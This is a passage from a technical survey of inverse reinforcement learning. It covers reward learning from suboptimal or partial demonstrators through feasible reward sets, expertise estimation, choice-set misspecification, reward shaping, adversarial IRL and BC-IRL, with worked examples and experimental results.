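In their own method, a person marks the moment when each correction begins. The model then learns, again through a logistic loss on pairs, to rate that moment below the ones shortly before and after it. Away from the retries, it still learns to rate later moments higher. The model scored 0.74 on the same measure, though it had the advantage of having trained on marked retries from the same tasks.

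The tests on a real robot arm are stronger evidence. The researchers used the models to weight each part of the demonstrations when the robot copied them, and gave the robot 20 attempts at each of four tasks. Its average success rate was 41% when it copied everything equally, 63% with weights from a progress model and 80% with weights from the model trained on retries.

Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a retry does not always correct a mistake, since people also retry things to explore. Someone arranging a desk may put the lamp on the left and then on the right to see which she likes. A progress model would rate the second position higher because it came later. The new method would also rate it higher if someone had marked the move as a correction. Marking the move correctly would require knowing whether she was fixing a mistake or still deciding.

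## Many partial experts and no complete one

A ranking puts demonstrators in a single order, which does not suit people who are good at different things. One taxi driver may know the short cuts only in the north of a city, and another only those in the south. Neither is better overall, but together they know the short cuts for the whole city.

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* whether an algorithm can recover the reward from partial experts when none of them is optimal. Their method requires an upper bound on each demonstrator's suboptimality gap, the difference between the best achievable return and her own, but it does not require a ranking of the demonstrators. Someone has to specify these bounds, and the method then keeps every reward function consistent with all of them.

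### From declared bounds to constraints

An occupancy measure records how much of its time a policy spends taking each action in each state, with later steps discounted:

$$d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\, E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbf{1}\{s_t = s,\ a_t = a\}\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the policy takes action a in state s at step t, and 0 otherwise. The factor 1 − γ makes the entries add up to 1. With γ = 0.5, someone who turns left once and then drives straight forever has an occupancy of 0.5 for the left turn and 0.5 in total for driving straight. Occupancy measures are like Abbeel and Ng's feature expectations with one feature for each state-action pair.

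The return of a policy, on the same scale, is $r \cdot d$, the sum of each pair's reward times its occupancy. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be nonnegative and sum to 1. Without a rule like this, dividing every reward by a large enough number would shrink every gap enough to satisfy any positive bound.

Suppose demonstrator k has occupancy $d_k$ and a declared bound $\varepsilon_k$. Her feasible reward set contains every r for which

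$$\max_{d}\; r \cdot d \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k,$$

where the maximum covers all possible policies. For any one alternative policy, this says that $r \cdot (d - d_k) \le \varepsilon_k$, which is a linear inequality in r. Listing every alternative would take too long, so Kim and colleagues use a standard device from linear programming. They give each state a number v(s), an upper estimate of the best return from there, and require

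$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a,$$

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu_0(s)\, v(s) \;-\; r \cdot d_k \;\le\; \varepsilon_k \quad \text{for every } k,$$

where $\mu_0(s)$ is the probability of starting in state s. A reward is in the joint feasible set if some v satisfies all these inequalities at once. The joint set is the intersection of the demonstrators' individual sets. If there is one demonstrator and her bound is zero, it is the ordinary feasible set of IRL with an optimal expert.

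### Three options and two people

In a task with one step and three options, x, y and z, an option's occupancy is how often someone picks it. One person always picks x and another always picks y, and each is within 0.1 of the best option.

| Rewards for x, y, z | Gap of the person who takes x | Gap of the person who takes y | Survives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | No |
| 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
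| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.35, 0.4, 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes |

The first person's choices are consistent with about 40% of all possible rewards, measured by area. Adding the second person's choices reduces this to about 8%. Her choices also lower the highest possible reward for z, which nobody took, from 0.55 to 0.4. But they don't settle whether z is the best option, because it is still best under roughly 9% of the remaining rewards, the same share as before.

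Kim and colleagues offer a way for the designer to settle this, by requiring the estimate v to exceed by some margin the value of every action that no demonstrator took. A margin of 0.15 would force z to be worth at least 0.05 less than x and y. Neither person's behaviour provides any evidence for that gap, so the designer would be assuming it.

### When another demonstrator helps

Each demonstrator only adds constraints, so a new one can shrink the feasible set but never enlarge it. The set shrinks exactly when the new demonstrator's declared bound is smaller than the largest gap she would have under any reward still in the set. For example, a second person who always takes x, with the same bound of 0.1, does not shrink the set, because her gap is already at most 0.1 under every reward in it.

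Checking every surviving reward may be laborious, so Kim and colleagues also give a simpler test. Let |Z| be the number of state–action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the share of her time that the newcomer to the group spends outside them. Her data are certain to shrink the set if

$$\varepsilon' < \frac{\alpha}{|Z|}.$$

This is because a reward spread evenly over the pairs already visited makes every earlier demonstrator optimal, but the new one loses α/|Z| under it, so a bound below α/|Z| on her loss rules that reward out. In the example, someone who always takes z has α = 1, and |Z| is 2, so any bound below 0.5 is enough. The exact test allows slightly larger bounds. The reward (0.55, 0.45, 0) is also compatible with the first two people, and she would lose 0.55 under it, so a bound of 0.52 would shrink the set as well.

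### Two guarantees, and what they require

A smaller set is useful only if it still contains the right rewards. Kim and colleagues assume that every declared bound is true, so no constraint removes a reward they want to recover. They measure the remaining error as the largest gap that the truly best policy, with occupancy $d^*$, has under any reward left in the set.

Their first guarantee applies when the demonstrators are collectively close to the best policy. It allows any weighted average of their occupancies, with the bounds averaged in the same way, and states that

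$$\text{error} \;\le\; \min_{(d,\varepsilon)}\; \big(\|d - d^*\|_1 + \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\|d - d^*\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences between the two occupancies. Under any surviving reward, the average demonstrator falls short by at most ε. Replacing her behaviour with the best behaviour changes the return by at most the distance between them, because no single reward exceeds 1. If a person takes the best of several options 95% of the time and her bound is 0.05, the distance is 0.1 and the error is at most 0.15.

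This helps little when the demonstrators are specialists. Suppose a trip starts at junction A or junction B with equal probability and consists of one turn, correct or wrong. The first driver always turns correctly at A and wrongly at B, and the second does the opposite. On average they turn wrongly half the time, so the distance between their average occupancy and the best occupancy is 1. The guarantee then allows an error above 1, which is larger than any possible gap.

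The second guarantee does not require anyone to be close to optimal. It promises an error of at most δ if the demonstrators can expose every reward that is wrong by more than δ. Take such a reward, $\tilde r$. There must be a demonstrator k, and another reward r′ under which the best policy really is optimal, such that

$$(\tilde r - r') \cdot (d^* - d_k) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon_k - \delta \;\le\; \text{gap of } k \text{ under } r' \;\le\; \varepsilon_k.$$

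By the second condition, k is almost at her limit under r′, so the best policy under r′ beats her there by at least $\varepsilon_k - \delta$. By the first condition, that policy beats her by even more under $\tilde r$. But it also falls short of the optimum under $\tilde r$ by more than δ, so k falls short by more than $\varepsilon_k$, and her constraint rules out $\tilde r$. For example, if k's bound is 0.1 and δ = 0.04, a reward that puts the policy 0.05 below the optimum and k another 0.07 below the policy is ruled out, because k's total shortfall is 0.12.

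Kim and colleagues describe this as needing only sufficient coverage, but the bounds must be nearly tight for some suitable reward, and having a demonstrator for every important decision does not always ensure that. The two drivers, for example, cover both junctions. If each correct turn has a reward of 0.5, the best return is 0.5 and each driver gets 0.25, so each has a gap of 0.25. If each wrong turn has a reward of 0.5 instead, each driver has the same gap. Even true, tight bounds therefore do not rule out the reversed reward, under which the policy that is best for the first reward earns nothing. This does not contradict the theorem, whose conditions fail here because that policy does not beat either driver under the reversed reward.

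Coverage also cannot bring the error to zero while every bound is above zero. If a reward is almost equal everywhere but slightly favours the wrong behaviour, every demonstrator falls so little short of optimal under it that all the bounds are satisfied.

### Twenty portals

Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid where the goal is one corner and the starting square is random. Twenty squares are entrances to portals that lead to other squares. In one experiment, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on, up to the twentieth, who knew them all. In the other, each demonstrator knew one portal and took the best route as if the other 19 did not exist. Every demonstrator supplied 100 runs of 40 steps.

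The feasible set still contained many rewards, including one under which all behaviour is equally good. To choose among them, the researchers picked a baseline policy they assumed was much worse than the demonstrators, then selected the reward under which the average demonstrator outperformed that baseline by the most. Other researchers choose the centre of the set. The table shows how far the best policy under the chosen reward fell short, averaged over 20 random maps.

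| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Each knows one more portal than the last | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single portal | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Each knows a single portal | Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The most important result is in the third row, where the demonstrators never got any better but the error fell by almost nine-tenths as they covered more portals. Maximum-entropy IRL learned almost nothing from the extra 19.

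The grid avoids the problem of the two junctions, probably because its demonstrators all know the goal. They lack knowledge of the map, but the algorithm has it. Its constraints include the transition probabilities, which describe what each portal does, so a reward for reaching the goal favours a useful portal even if most demonstrators walk past it.

The error measure can also be low for uninformative rewards, and a constant reward would have an error of zero. The comparison with a baseline prevents the method from choosing a constant reward, but testing policies trained on the learned rewards would have been more convincing.

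### Why fitting pooled behaviour fails

In the second portal experiment, only one of the 20 demonstrators knows any given portal, and the other 19 ignore it. Maximum-entropy IRL, which fits one reward to all the runs, tends to fit this behavior by assigning a lower reward to entering the portal. Adding more demonstrators of the same kind does not help, because 19 in 20 of them still would not know the portal.

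In a smaller example, four people choose between x and y, and x is better. One takes x 98% of the time and has a declared bound of 0.02. The other three always take y and have a bound of 1, so they might be as bad as possible. Because x is chosen only about a quarter of the time, maximum-entropy IRL with β = 1 for everyone assigns the whole reward to y. In the feasible-set method, the three bounds of 1 exclude no reward functions, and the first person's bound means that y can be better than x by at most about 0.02. Giving her a higher β in maximum-entropy IRL would increase her influence, but Kim and colleagues prove that, for any fixed positive values of β, enough careless people will outweigh her.

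They prove that ranking can fail in a similar way. Suppose x is worth 1 and y and z are worth nothing. One person always takes x, two take y 95% of the time and x otherwise, and a fourth always takes z. The algorithm is given three correct comparisons, which rank each of the first three people above the fourth. Two of these comparisons mostly favour y, so the reward that best fits all three assigns all the value to y. This example leaves out the comparisons between the person who always takes x and the two who mostly take y. T-REX would normally include those, and adding them moves all the value to x. The proof therefore shows that a correct but incomplete set of comparisons can produce the wrong reward.

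### Five people who each know one tool

Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The tasks were arithmetic questions that required one to five calls to tools for adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and raising to a power. Each of five simulated demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the other four. The researchers trained a scoring model on the demonstrators' answers, then checked how often it scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name.

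The feasible-set method was right in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five, averaging 70.2%. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32.3%, which is worse than guessing. On any line, four of the five demonstrators write "unknown", so most of the pooled answers are wrong.

The new method had an advantage in this comparison because it also used a baseline answer in which every tool name was "unknown". A demonstrator's answer differs from this baseline only in the lines she got right, so labelling the baseline as worse identifies which parts of her answer to value. Maximum-entropy IRL did not have this information.

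### Adding amateurs to an expert

Kim and colleagues extend an earlier result that required one optimal expert. Poiani, Curti and colleagues, in *Sub-optimal Experts mitigate Ambiguity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a racing team that can watch professionals, test drivers and trainees. Watching only the best driver shows that the lines she avoids are no better than hers, but they could be slightly worse or disastrous. If a trainee takes one of those lines and is known to lose little overall, that line can't be disastrous.

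For example, in the street grid from the first section, the best driver never uses the street from b to c, and her route is consistent with any cost of 5 or more for that street. Suppose a second driver takes the route a–b–c–f–g–h, and we know that her route costs at most 6 more than the best one. Her route costs 13 plus the cost of the street from b to c, and the best route costs 18, so the street must cost between 5 and 11. Its true cost is 9.

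The extra driver is informative only if she behaves differently from the expert and still performs fairly well. Even then, estimating the smaller set is never easier in the worst case than estimating the set for one expert, as Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) prove in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*. Estimating the smaller set can take far more observations when the additional experts rarely choose some of their actions.

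### Estimating expertise from the data

Another approach is to let the algorithm estimate how good each demonstrator is. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, first prove that ordinary IRL on pooled data earns exactly the average of the demonstrators' returns, if each supplies the same number of runs. Their own method, IRLEED, allows each person two kinds of imperfection. She acts on a reward $r + e_i$, where r is the true reward and $e_i$ is her personal error about it, and she chooses with her own reliability $\beta_i$:

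$$P_i(a \mid s) \propto \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{r+e_i}(s,a)\big).$$

The algorithm fits r, the errors and the reliabilities together. In this model, unlike in the portal experiments, the demonstrators can be wrong about the reward itself.

The data do not determine how to divide $r + e_i$ into the shared reward $r$ and the personal error $e_i$. The algorithm could set $r$ to zero and attribute everything to personal error. Beliaev and Pedarsani discourage this by penalising large errors, which in effect assumes that the shared reward lies in the middle of what people believe. If three equally reliable people act as if a café were worth 5, 6 and 7, a penalty on squared errors gives a shared value of 6. If the three overrate the café by 2 on average, that shared value is also 2 too high.

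In the grid experiments, IRLEED improved on maximum-entropy IRL by 30.3% on average, but the researchers had drawn the demonstrators' errors at random around zero, so the errors tended to cancel out, as the penalty assumes. On a simulated moon landing with biased and noisy demonstrators, IRLEED achieved 1.28 times the best demonstrator's return, compared with 0.68 for the algorithm it builds on. IRLEED also made some use of poor human data. In the Atari game Q\*bert, its score rose from 8,049 with a simulated expert alone to 9,336 when the researchers added recordings of human players. Those recordings were nearly useless on their own because they came from a web version of the game with different colours and timing.

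Beliaev and Pedarsani do not guarantee that IRLEED finds a better reward than ordinary IRL, and they examined the learned rewards only in the grid. Kim and colleagues did not test IRLEED directly. Their maximum-entropy baseline used fixed reliabilities and had no term for personal errors.

*Imitating the Imperfect* estimates an overall skill level for each demonstrator and the probability that a given action is optimal. It assumes that everyone mixes the same good policy and the same bad one, in different proportions. People who each know a different portal do not fit this assumption, because they differ in where they are good.

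### Where the bounds come from

IRLEED replaces declared bounds with an assumption about how people's errors are distributed. Kim and colleagues avoid that assumption by using declared bounds, but a bound on how far a demonstrator falls short of optimal is a claim about her return under the true reward. A supervisor who declares that a driver is within 0.1 of optimal has judged her driving, much as Syed and Schapire's designer judged which features were good. The bounds come from that judgment rather than from the demonstrations, which carry no rewards.

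Poiani and colleagues show that a bound need not come from someone who knows the reward. One of their examples is a person who maximises the right reward but uses a discount factor of γ′ instead of γ. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, her gap is at most

$$\frac{2\,|\gamma - \gamma'|}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma')}.$$

With γ = 0.9 and γ′ = 0.89, the bound is about 1.8 out of a maximum return of 10. With γ′ = 0.8, it is 10, which excludes nothing. A similar bound holds for someone who is wrong about how her actions affect the world. Both examples require the demonstrator to be optimal for the right reward apart from one mistake, so she has to know what she wants. The third example bounds the gap of anyone who acts almost like the optimal expert, which doesn't help if there is no such expert.

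Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unknown. They suggest tuning them, starting with loose bounds and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data and how badly the learned reward violates the constraints. Measuring performance requires some standard of good behaviour, so it reintroduces information about the reward. Monitoring violations avoids this but can miss serious mistakes. Suppose the true rewards in the three-option example are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Tightening both bounds from 0.1 to 0.05 rules out the true reward, yet no violation appears, because (0.5, 0.5, 0) satisfies every constraint even when both bounds are zero.

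The portal experiment suggests that rough bounds can work. The researchers used a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, including the one who knew all 20 portals. But this bound can exclude only rewards that put more than a tenth of the total on one of the grid's 2,000 state–action pairs, because no policy's return can exceed the largest single reward. The choice among the many remaining rewards depended on the baseline, which somebody had to judge bad.

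Someone who does not know her own reward, like the newcomer choosing between cafés, cannot supply the bound. A friend who knows her tastes might be able to, but then the friend is the one who knows the reward.

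## What a learned reward says about states nobody visited

A bound on someone's error gives more information about the options she took than about the ones she left alone. Suppose a person starts at A and can go to B or C. Reaching B gives no reward, but B leads to a goal with a reward of 1. C is a dead end. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route through B is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 at the start. She always takes it, so C never appears in her demonstrations.

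Suppose the observer knows the rewards at B and the goal. If the demonstrator is optimal, the reward at C is at most 0.9, but it could be 0.89 or −1,000 without changing what she does. If her return may fall up to 0.2 short of the best possible, the reward at C could be as high as 1.1, which is more than the return from her route. A machine that adopted that reward would go to C, and nothing in her demonstrations would show that this was a mistake.

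### Why she never goes to C

She may dislike C, be unable to reach it, or not know that it exists. Her behaviour looks the same in all three cases, but it is evidence about C's reward only if she knew about C and could have gone there. Suppose C's reward is either 0 or 2, and the observer initially considers these equally likely. If C is open and she knows about it, noisy optimality with β = 1 implies that she chooses B 71% of the time when C's reward is 0 and 25% of the time when it is 2. Five trips through B then lower the probability that C's reward is 2 from 50% to about 0.5%. If the road to C is blocked, or she has never heard of C, she would make the same five trips whatever its reward, and the probability should stay at 50%.

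A person's choice set is the set of options she actually chooses among. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she has not noticed a cheaper, fuller packet in the same shop. A robot that assumes she saw both concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

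They tested such mistakes on small grids with a goal and patches of lava. A simulated person demonstrated the best route in her choice set, and a robot inferred her reward while assuming a different set. The table shows how much return the robot lost compared with one that knew the real set. A negative number means the wrong assumption happened to help.

| Choice set the robot assumed | Could the person show the best route in either set? | Average loss |
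|---|---|---|
| Part of the real one | Yes | 0.04 |
| The real one and more | Yes | −0.04 |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | −0.001 |
| The real one and more | No | 0.228 |
| Partly overlapping | No | 2.059 |

With 24 trials per row and widely scattered results, the differences among the first four rows could be due to chance. The median loss was zero in every row, and the last row's average was high because a few trials had large losses, the largest being 24.7. Such losses can happen when the person's route is the worst one in the robot's set. In one example, she can choose only between two long routes through lava, and she takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot compares it with shorter routes through less lava, which she could not have taken, and infers that she wants long trips and lava.

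Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should assume a large choice set, because this makes the case in the last row less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend a small set. In their example, someone steers a robot arm with a joystick to carry a cup of coffee, and the best she can do is spill three-quarters of it. A robot that assumes she could have kept the cup upright infers that she wanted to spill. Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, in the worst case, a robot that overestimates a perfectly rational person's choice set becomes certain of the wrong reward, while a robot that underestimates it learns nothing. This is because if the person's demonstration is the only option in the assumed set, it is the best option under every reward.

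The table helps explain the disagreement. If the robot assumes the demonstrator had too few options but includes the one she chose, the result belongs in the first row. If it assumes too many, the result belongs in the second row when she can show the best route and in the fourth when she cannot. Non-experts often cannot, so the advice to assume too few options suits them better.

The robot can't wait for the teacher to reveal her limits, because she is trying to teach and will avoid showing her worst behavior. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that a fairly reliable teacher (β = 5), who can either tilt the cup or turn it over completely, has at most a 29% chance of turning it over even once in 50 demonstrations. Their robot therefore generates alternatives itself by making noisier or simpler versions of her demonstrations. They point out that methods like D-REX, which rank a demonstration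 above noisy copies of it, are a special case of this approach.

### Where the missing numbers come from

A learned reward usually assigns C a number anyway. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, C gets its number from the features it shares with places she visited. For example, if B and C are both car parks and the designer included no other feature that applies to them, C gets B's reward of 0. A neural network without hand-chosen features extrapolates from whatever C resembles in its training data. This extrapolation worked for T-REX in Space Invaders but not in Pong.

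A prior can also determine the reward estimated for a state nobody visited. Suppose the observer initially considers every reward from −1 to 1 equally likely for C. Seeing an optimal person avoid C rules out rewards above 0.9, and the average of the rest is −0.05. If the initial range had been −10 to 10, the same behaviour would have led to an average of −4.55.

*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that even a prior that treats all rewards in a range equally can favour some behaviour before anyone has acted. Suppose B has two exits, each leading to a different final place, and all rewards are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 1. Going to B is then the better choice about 62% of the time, because two exits give two chances of a good ending.

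Lazzati and Metelli sort the rules for choosing a reward from the feasible set into three groups. To see how they differ, suppose the road from B to the goal closes, and the machine must either stay at A for a reward of 0 or go to C for a reward between −1 and 0.9.

- A "best-case" method takes any reward in the set, so the machine goes to C if that reward happens to be positive there. It does well if the reward is the true one.
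- A "worst-case" method limits the largest possible loss. The machine goes to C with a probability of 0.47, which keeps its expected loss to 0.47 or less whatever C pays.
- An average-case method minimises the average loss over the set. With all values equally likely, C is worth −0.05 on average, so the machine stays at A.

Averaging has a convenient property. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the policy with the lowest average loss is also the best policy for the average reward, which Lazzati and Metelli call the centroid. They replace the uniform prior with one that gives equal weight to every deterministic policy. For a demonstrator who is optimal and always takes the same action in a given state, the centroid is then, up to rescaling,

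$$r(s,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if she visits } s \text{ and takes } a \text{ there} \\ 0 & \text{if she visits } s \text{ and does not take } a \\ 1/A & \text{if she never visits } s, \end{cases}$$

where A is the number of actions. In a state she visits, her action is the best one under every reward in the set. In a state she never visits, each action is the best one in an equal share of cases, which gives 1/A. At C, the centroid therefore makes no distinction between actions.

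This is a reasonable way to represent ignorance, but it doesn't reveal what the demonstrator was trying to do. In simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, Lazzati and Metelli changed the controls so that the action for moving right moved the agent left. The best policy for the centroid still mostly repeated the demonstrator's actions in the squares where she had taken them. If she had been pressing right to reach something on the right, she would want the machine to press left after the change.

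### Rewards that agree until the roads change

Different rewards can also produce exactly the same behaviour in every state of one environment and different behaviour in another. Reward shaping shows how. Give each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add the discounted change in potential to the reward of each action:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

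Along any route, the potential added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, so the net amount added depends only on the start and the end. If the final states have zero potential, the ranking of the routes does not change.

In the example, let Φ be 1 at B and 0 everywhere else. The reward for going from A to B is now 0.9 instead of 0, and the reward for going from B to the goal is 0 instead of 1. The route is still worth 0.9, and the reward for C is unchanged. Shaping has moved the reward one step earlier, and nobody can detect this by watching her.

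Now suppose the road out of B leads back to A instead of to the goal, and that C gives a reward of 0.5. Under the original reward, going back and forth between A and B earns nothing, so the best choice is C. Under the shaped reward, each lap earns 0.9, so a machine that repeats it forever collects a discounted total of 0.9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 4.7. The shaping term no longer cancels because it was calculated for a road that led to the goal.

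### Adversarial IRL

Lazzati and Metelli report that, under a standard form of noisy optimality, if the observer knows how she behaves in every state, all the rewards that fit her policy differ only by shaping terms. A method that could remove those terms would recover a reward that works after the roads change. Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) designed adversarial IRL for this kind of transfer.

The method trains two networks against each other. One is a policy π, which tries to behave like the demonstrator. The other tries to tell her actions from the policy's, by estimating the probability that an action came from her as

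$$D = \frac{e^{R}}{e^{R} + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

When the discriminator can no longer tell the demonstrator's actions from the learner's, its output D is one half and R equals log π(a | s). If the demonstrator goes to B 80% of the time and to C 20% of the time, R is −0.22 for the first road and −1.61 for the second. These numbers are the logs of how often she takes each road, which is enough to imitate her. Lazzati and Metelli note that this reward is also the centroid under noisy optimality, and Fu, Luo and Levine had found that it can fail in new environments.

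As Szot, Zhang and colleagues explain in *BC-IRL* (2023), training therefore fits a reward and a separate shaping term, and only the reward carries over to the new task. Making the reward depend on the state alone helps to separate the two. If the reward at A is the same whichever road she takes out of it, shaping must add the same amount to both roads. It adds 0.9Φ(B) − Φ(A) to one and 0.9Φ(C) − Φ(A) to the other, so B and C must have the same potential. If links of this kind connect all the states, the potential is the same everywhere. The learned reward then differs from the true one only by a constant, which makes no difference in a task that never ends.

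This argument needs several conditions:

- The true reward depends only on the state.
- Each action has a certain outcome.
- States that can follow the same state link the whole environment together.
- The observer knows how the demonstrator behaves in every state and has the right model of her errors.

The network of A, B, C and the goal does not meet the third condition, because the goal can follow only B. A reward of 0.9 for being at B and a reward of 1 for being at the goal one step later lead to the same behaviour, so even a reward that depends only on the state could lead to the mistake with the circular road. The last condition also limits the argument to new roads between known states, so it doesn't establish what an unvisited state is worth.

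### Why learned rewards hug the path

Szot and colleagues tested whether learned rewards are useful in unvisited states. Their first task was to move a point across a flat surface to a goal in the middle. They gave four demonstrations, one from each corner. The reward learned by adversarial IRL looked like an X, with high values along the four paths and low values everywhere else.

The training objective explains the shape. Maximum-entropy IRL, which adversarial IRL approximates, minimises

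$$-\,\text{average reward of the demonstrations} \;+\; \log \sum_{\text{trajectories}} e^{\text{reward}}.$$

The first term raises rewards along the demonstrated paths, and the second lowers them along other paths, until the learner's behaviour matches the demonstrations. The objective does not require the reward to rise as the point approaches the goal from a place where nobody started. Hand-chosen features such as distance to the goal would produce this rise, but these rewards were neural networks that took only the point's position as input.

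BC-IRL trains the reward on two levels. On the inner level, the learner explores and takes an ordinary reinforcement learning step to earn more of the learned reward. On the outer level, the algorithm compares the updated policy's actions with the demonstrator's in the states the demonstrator visited. It then changes the reward so that the inner step would have brought the policy's actions closer to the demonstrator's.

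For example, let the policy be a single number, the length of its step to the right, which is currently 0.2. The demonstrator's step is 1. Let the reward be ψ times the length of the step, starting from ψ = 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, the inner step changes the policy to 0.2 + 0.1ψ, so the squared error is

$$(0.2 + 0.1\psi - 1)^2.$$

At ψ = 0, the slope of the error with respect to ψ is 2 × (−0.8) × 0.1 = −0.16, so the algorithm raises ψ to reduce the error. It judges a reward by whether it teaches the learner to act like the demonstrator, so states never get a high reward merely for appearing in a demonstration. Because the learner leaves the demonstrated paths while it explores, the reward has to give useful guidance off those paths too.

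### From a flat surface to a robot arm

On the flat surface, BC-IRL learned a reward that was highest near the goal and fell off in every direction. Szot and colleagues then trained new policies from scratch on each learned reward, starting either in the original areas or in areas that did not overlap with them. The table shows the final squared distance from the goal. Guided cost learning and f-IRL are two other maximum-entropy methods. The last column comes from a harder version of the task, with 100 demonstrations and an obstacle.

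| Method | Original starting areas | New starting areas | New starting areas, with obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Exact maximum-entropy IRL | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial IRL | 0.08 | 0.53 | 1.42 |
| f-IRL | 0.08 | 1.04 | 1.53 |
| Guided cost learning | 2.07 | 1.60 | 2.01 |

BC-IRL clearly did best without the obstacle. With the obstacle, its lead over exact maximum-entropy IRL was only 0.04, far less than BC-IRL's standard error of 0.65 over three training runs. A small network can easily represent a smooth bowl, which may have helped in the simpler task.

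The X-shaped reward was also less wrong than its score suggests. When the researchers trained a policy on it for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, the policy finished 0.08 from the goal. The X has its highest point close to the goal, and the learner eventually finds it. The reward's main problem was that it gave little guidance about which way to go. BC-IRL therefore did better in this task largely because its reward was easier to learn from.

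In the next task, a simulated robot arm with seven joints had to reach a point in space. The 100 demonstrations covered goals in a cube 0.2 metres wide. The researchers then drew goals from wider cubes and trained a new policy on each learned reward.

| Width of the cube | BC-IRL's reward | Adversarial IRL's reward | Copying the demonstrator's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100% | 96% | 86% |
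| 0.40 m | 100% | 94% | 56% |
| 0.55 m | 76% | 34% | 35% |

The widest cube has about 21 times the volume of the original, so nearly all of its goals were new. Adversarial IRL's reward did no better there than copying, which involves no reward. But this comparison does not test the kind of transfer adversarial IRL was built for, because the goals changed while the arm's dynamics stayed the same.

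A task with a three-fingered robot is weaker evidence. After a single demonstration, BC-IRL's error from the most varied starting positions was 0.006, compared with 0.012 for adversarial IRL. But BC-IRL was already more accurate from the original position, at 0.002 compared with 0.007. Its error roughly tripled in the new positions, while adversarial IRL's nearly doubled.

### If the demonstrator is not an expert

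Both methods assume the demonstrator is competent, and on the flat surface every demonstration reached the goal. BC-IRL's outer level uses the demonstrator's actions as the correct answers. Random errors partly cancel, as in the helicopter flights, because the average action minimizes the squared error. But if every demonstrator misjudges the distance and stops a metre short, BC-IRL has to learn a reward that makes the learner stop there too.

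A reward that generalises well could then do more harm than one that does not. The upside-down bowl would peak in the wrong place and guide a learner there from every direction. An X-shaped reward would contain the same mistake but give little guidance to a learner that started elsewhere.

Poor demonstrators have the advantage of visiting more states, just as a trainee racing driver may take a line that the best driver avoids. If a second person always goes to C, and her return is known to be at most 0.2 below the best return of 0.9, then the reward at C is at least 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. But if nobody can vouch for that bound and she went to C because she was lost, her visit is no evidence of whether C is good.

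### Roads that no recording shows

An observer with a fixed set of recordings may not know what happens after actions the recordings don't show. In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study what such an observer can infer about an optimal expert. Earlier definitions of the feasible reward set required the expert's policy to be optimal from every state, which the observer cannot check for states she never reaches. Their definition requires only that her policy achieve the best return from where she starts. At each state she reaches, her action must then be at least as good as taking any other action and acting optimally afterwards.

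The observer still cannot find this set from recordings alone, however many he has, unless they cover every action in every state. To know whether a different action would have been better, he must know what happens after actions that nobody took. Lazzati and colleagues therefore aim for two sets that he can learn. The smaller contains only rewards that are feasible whatever the untried actions lead to, and the larger contains every reward that is feasible for at least one way those actions could turn out.

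For example, suppose the second road from A leads either to C or to another dead end, D, and the observer does not know which. If the reward is at most 0.9 at both C and D, going to B is optimal either way, so the reward is in the smaller set. If the reward is 5 at C and 0 at D, going to B is optimal only if the road leads to D, so the reward is only in the larger set. If the reward is 5 at both, the observer can exclude it.

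The observer can always reward whatever the expert did, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's fully rational explanation. If he gives 0 to her actions and −1 to all others, her policy is optimal wherever the unknown roads lead, but a pleasant detour gets the same −1 as a cliff edge.

A person can show where a road leads without knowing the reward, because the reward does not affect where the road goes. Lazzati and colleagues allow for a second set of recordings from someone who tries more actions than the expert does. If a stranger wanders down the second road and ends up at D, the observer learns that the road leads there, even if she had no idea what she wanted, but he does not learn the reward at D.

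### Low error on the data

A learned reward can also have low average error on the data and still lead to high regret when a machine optimises it, as Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*.

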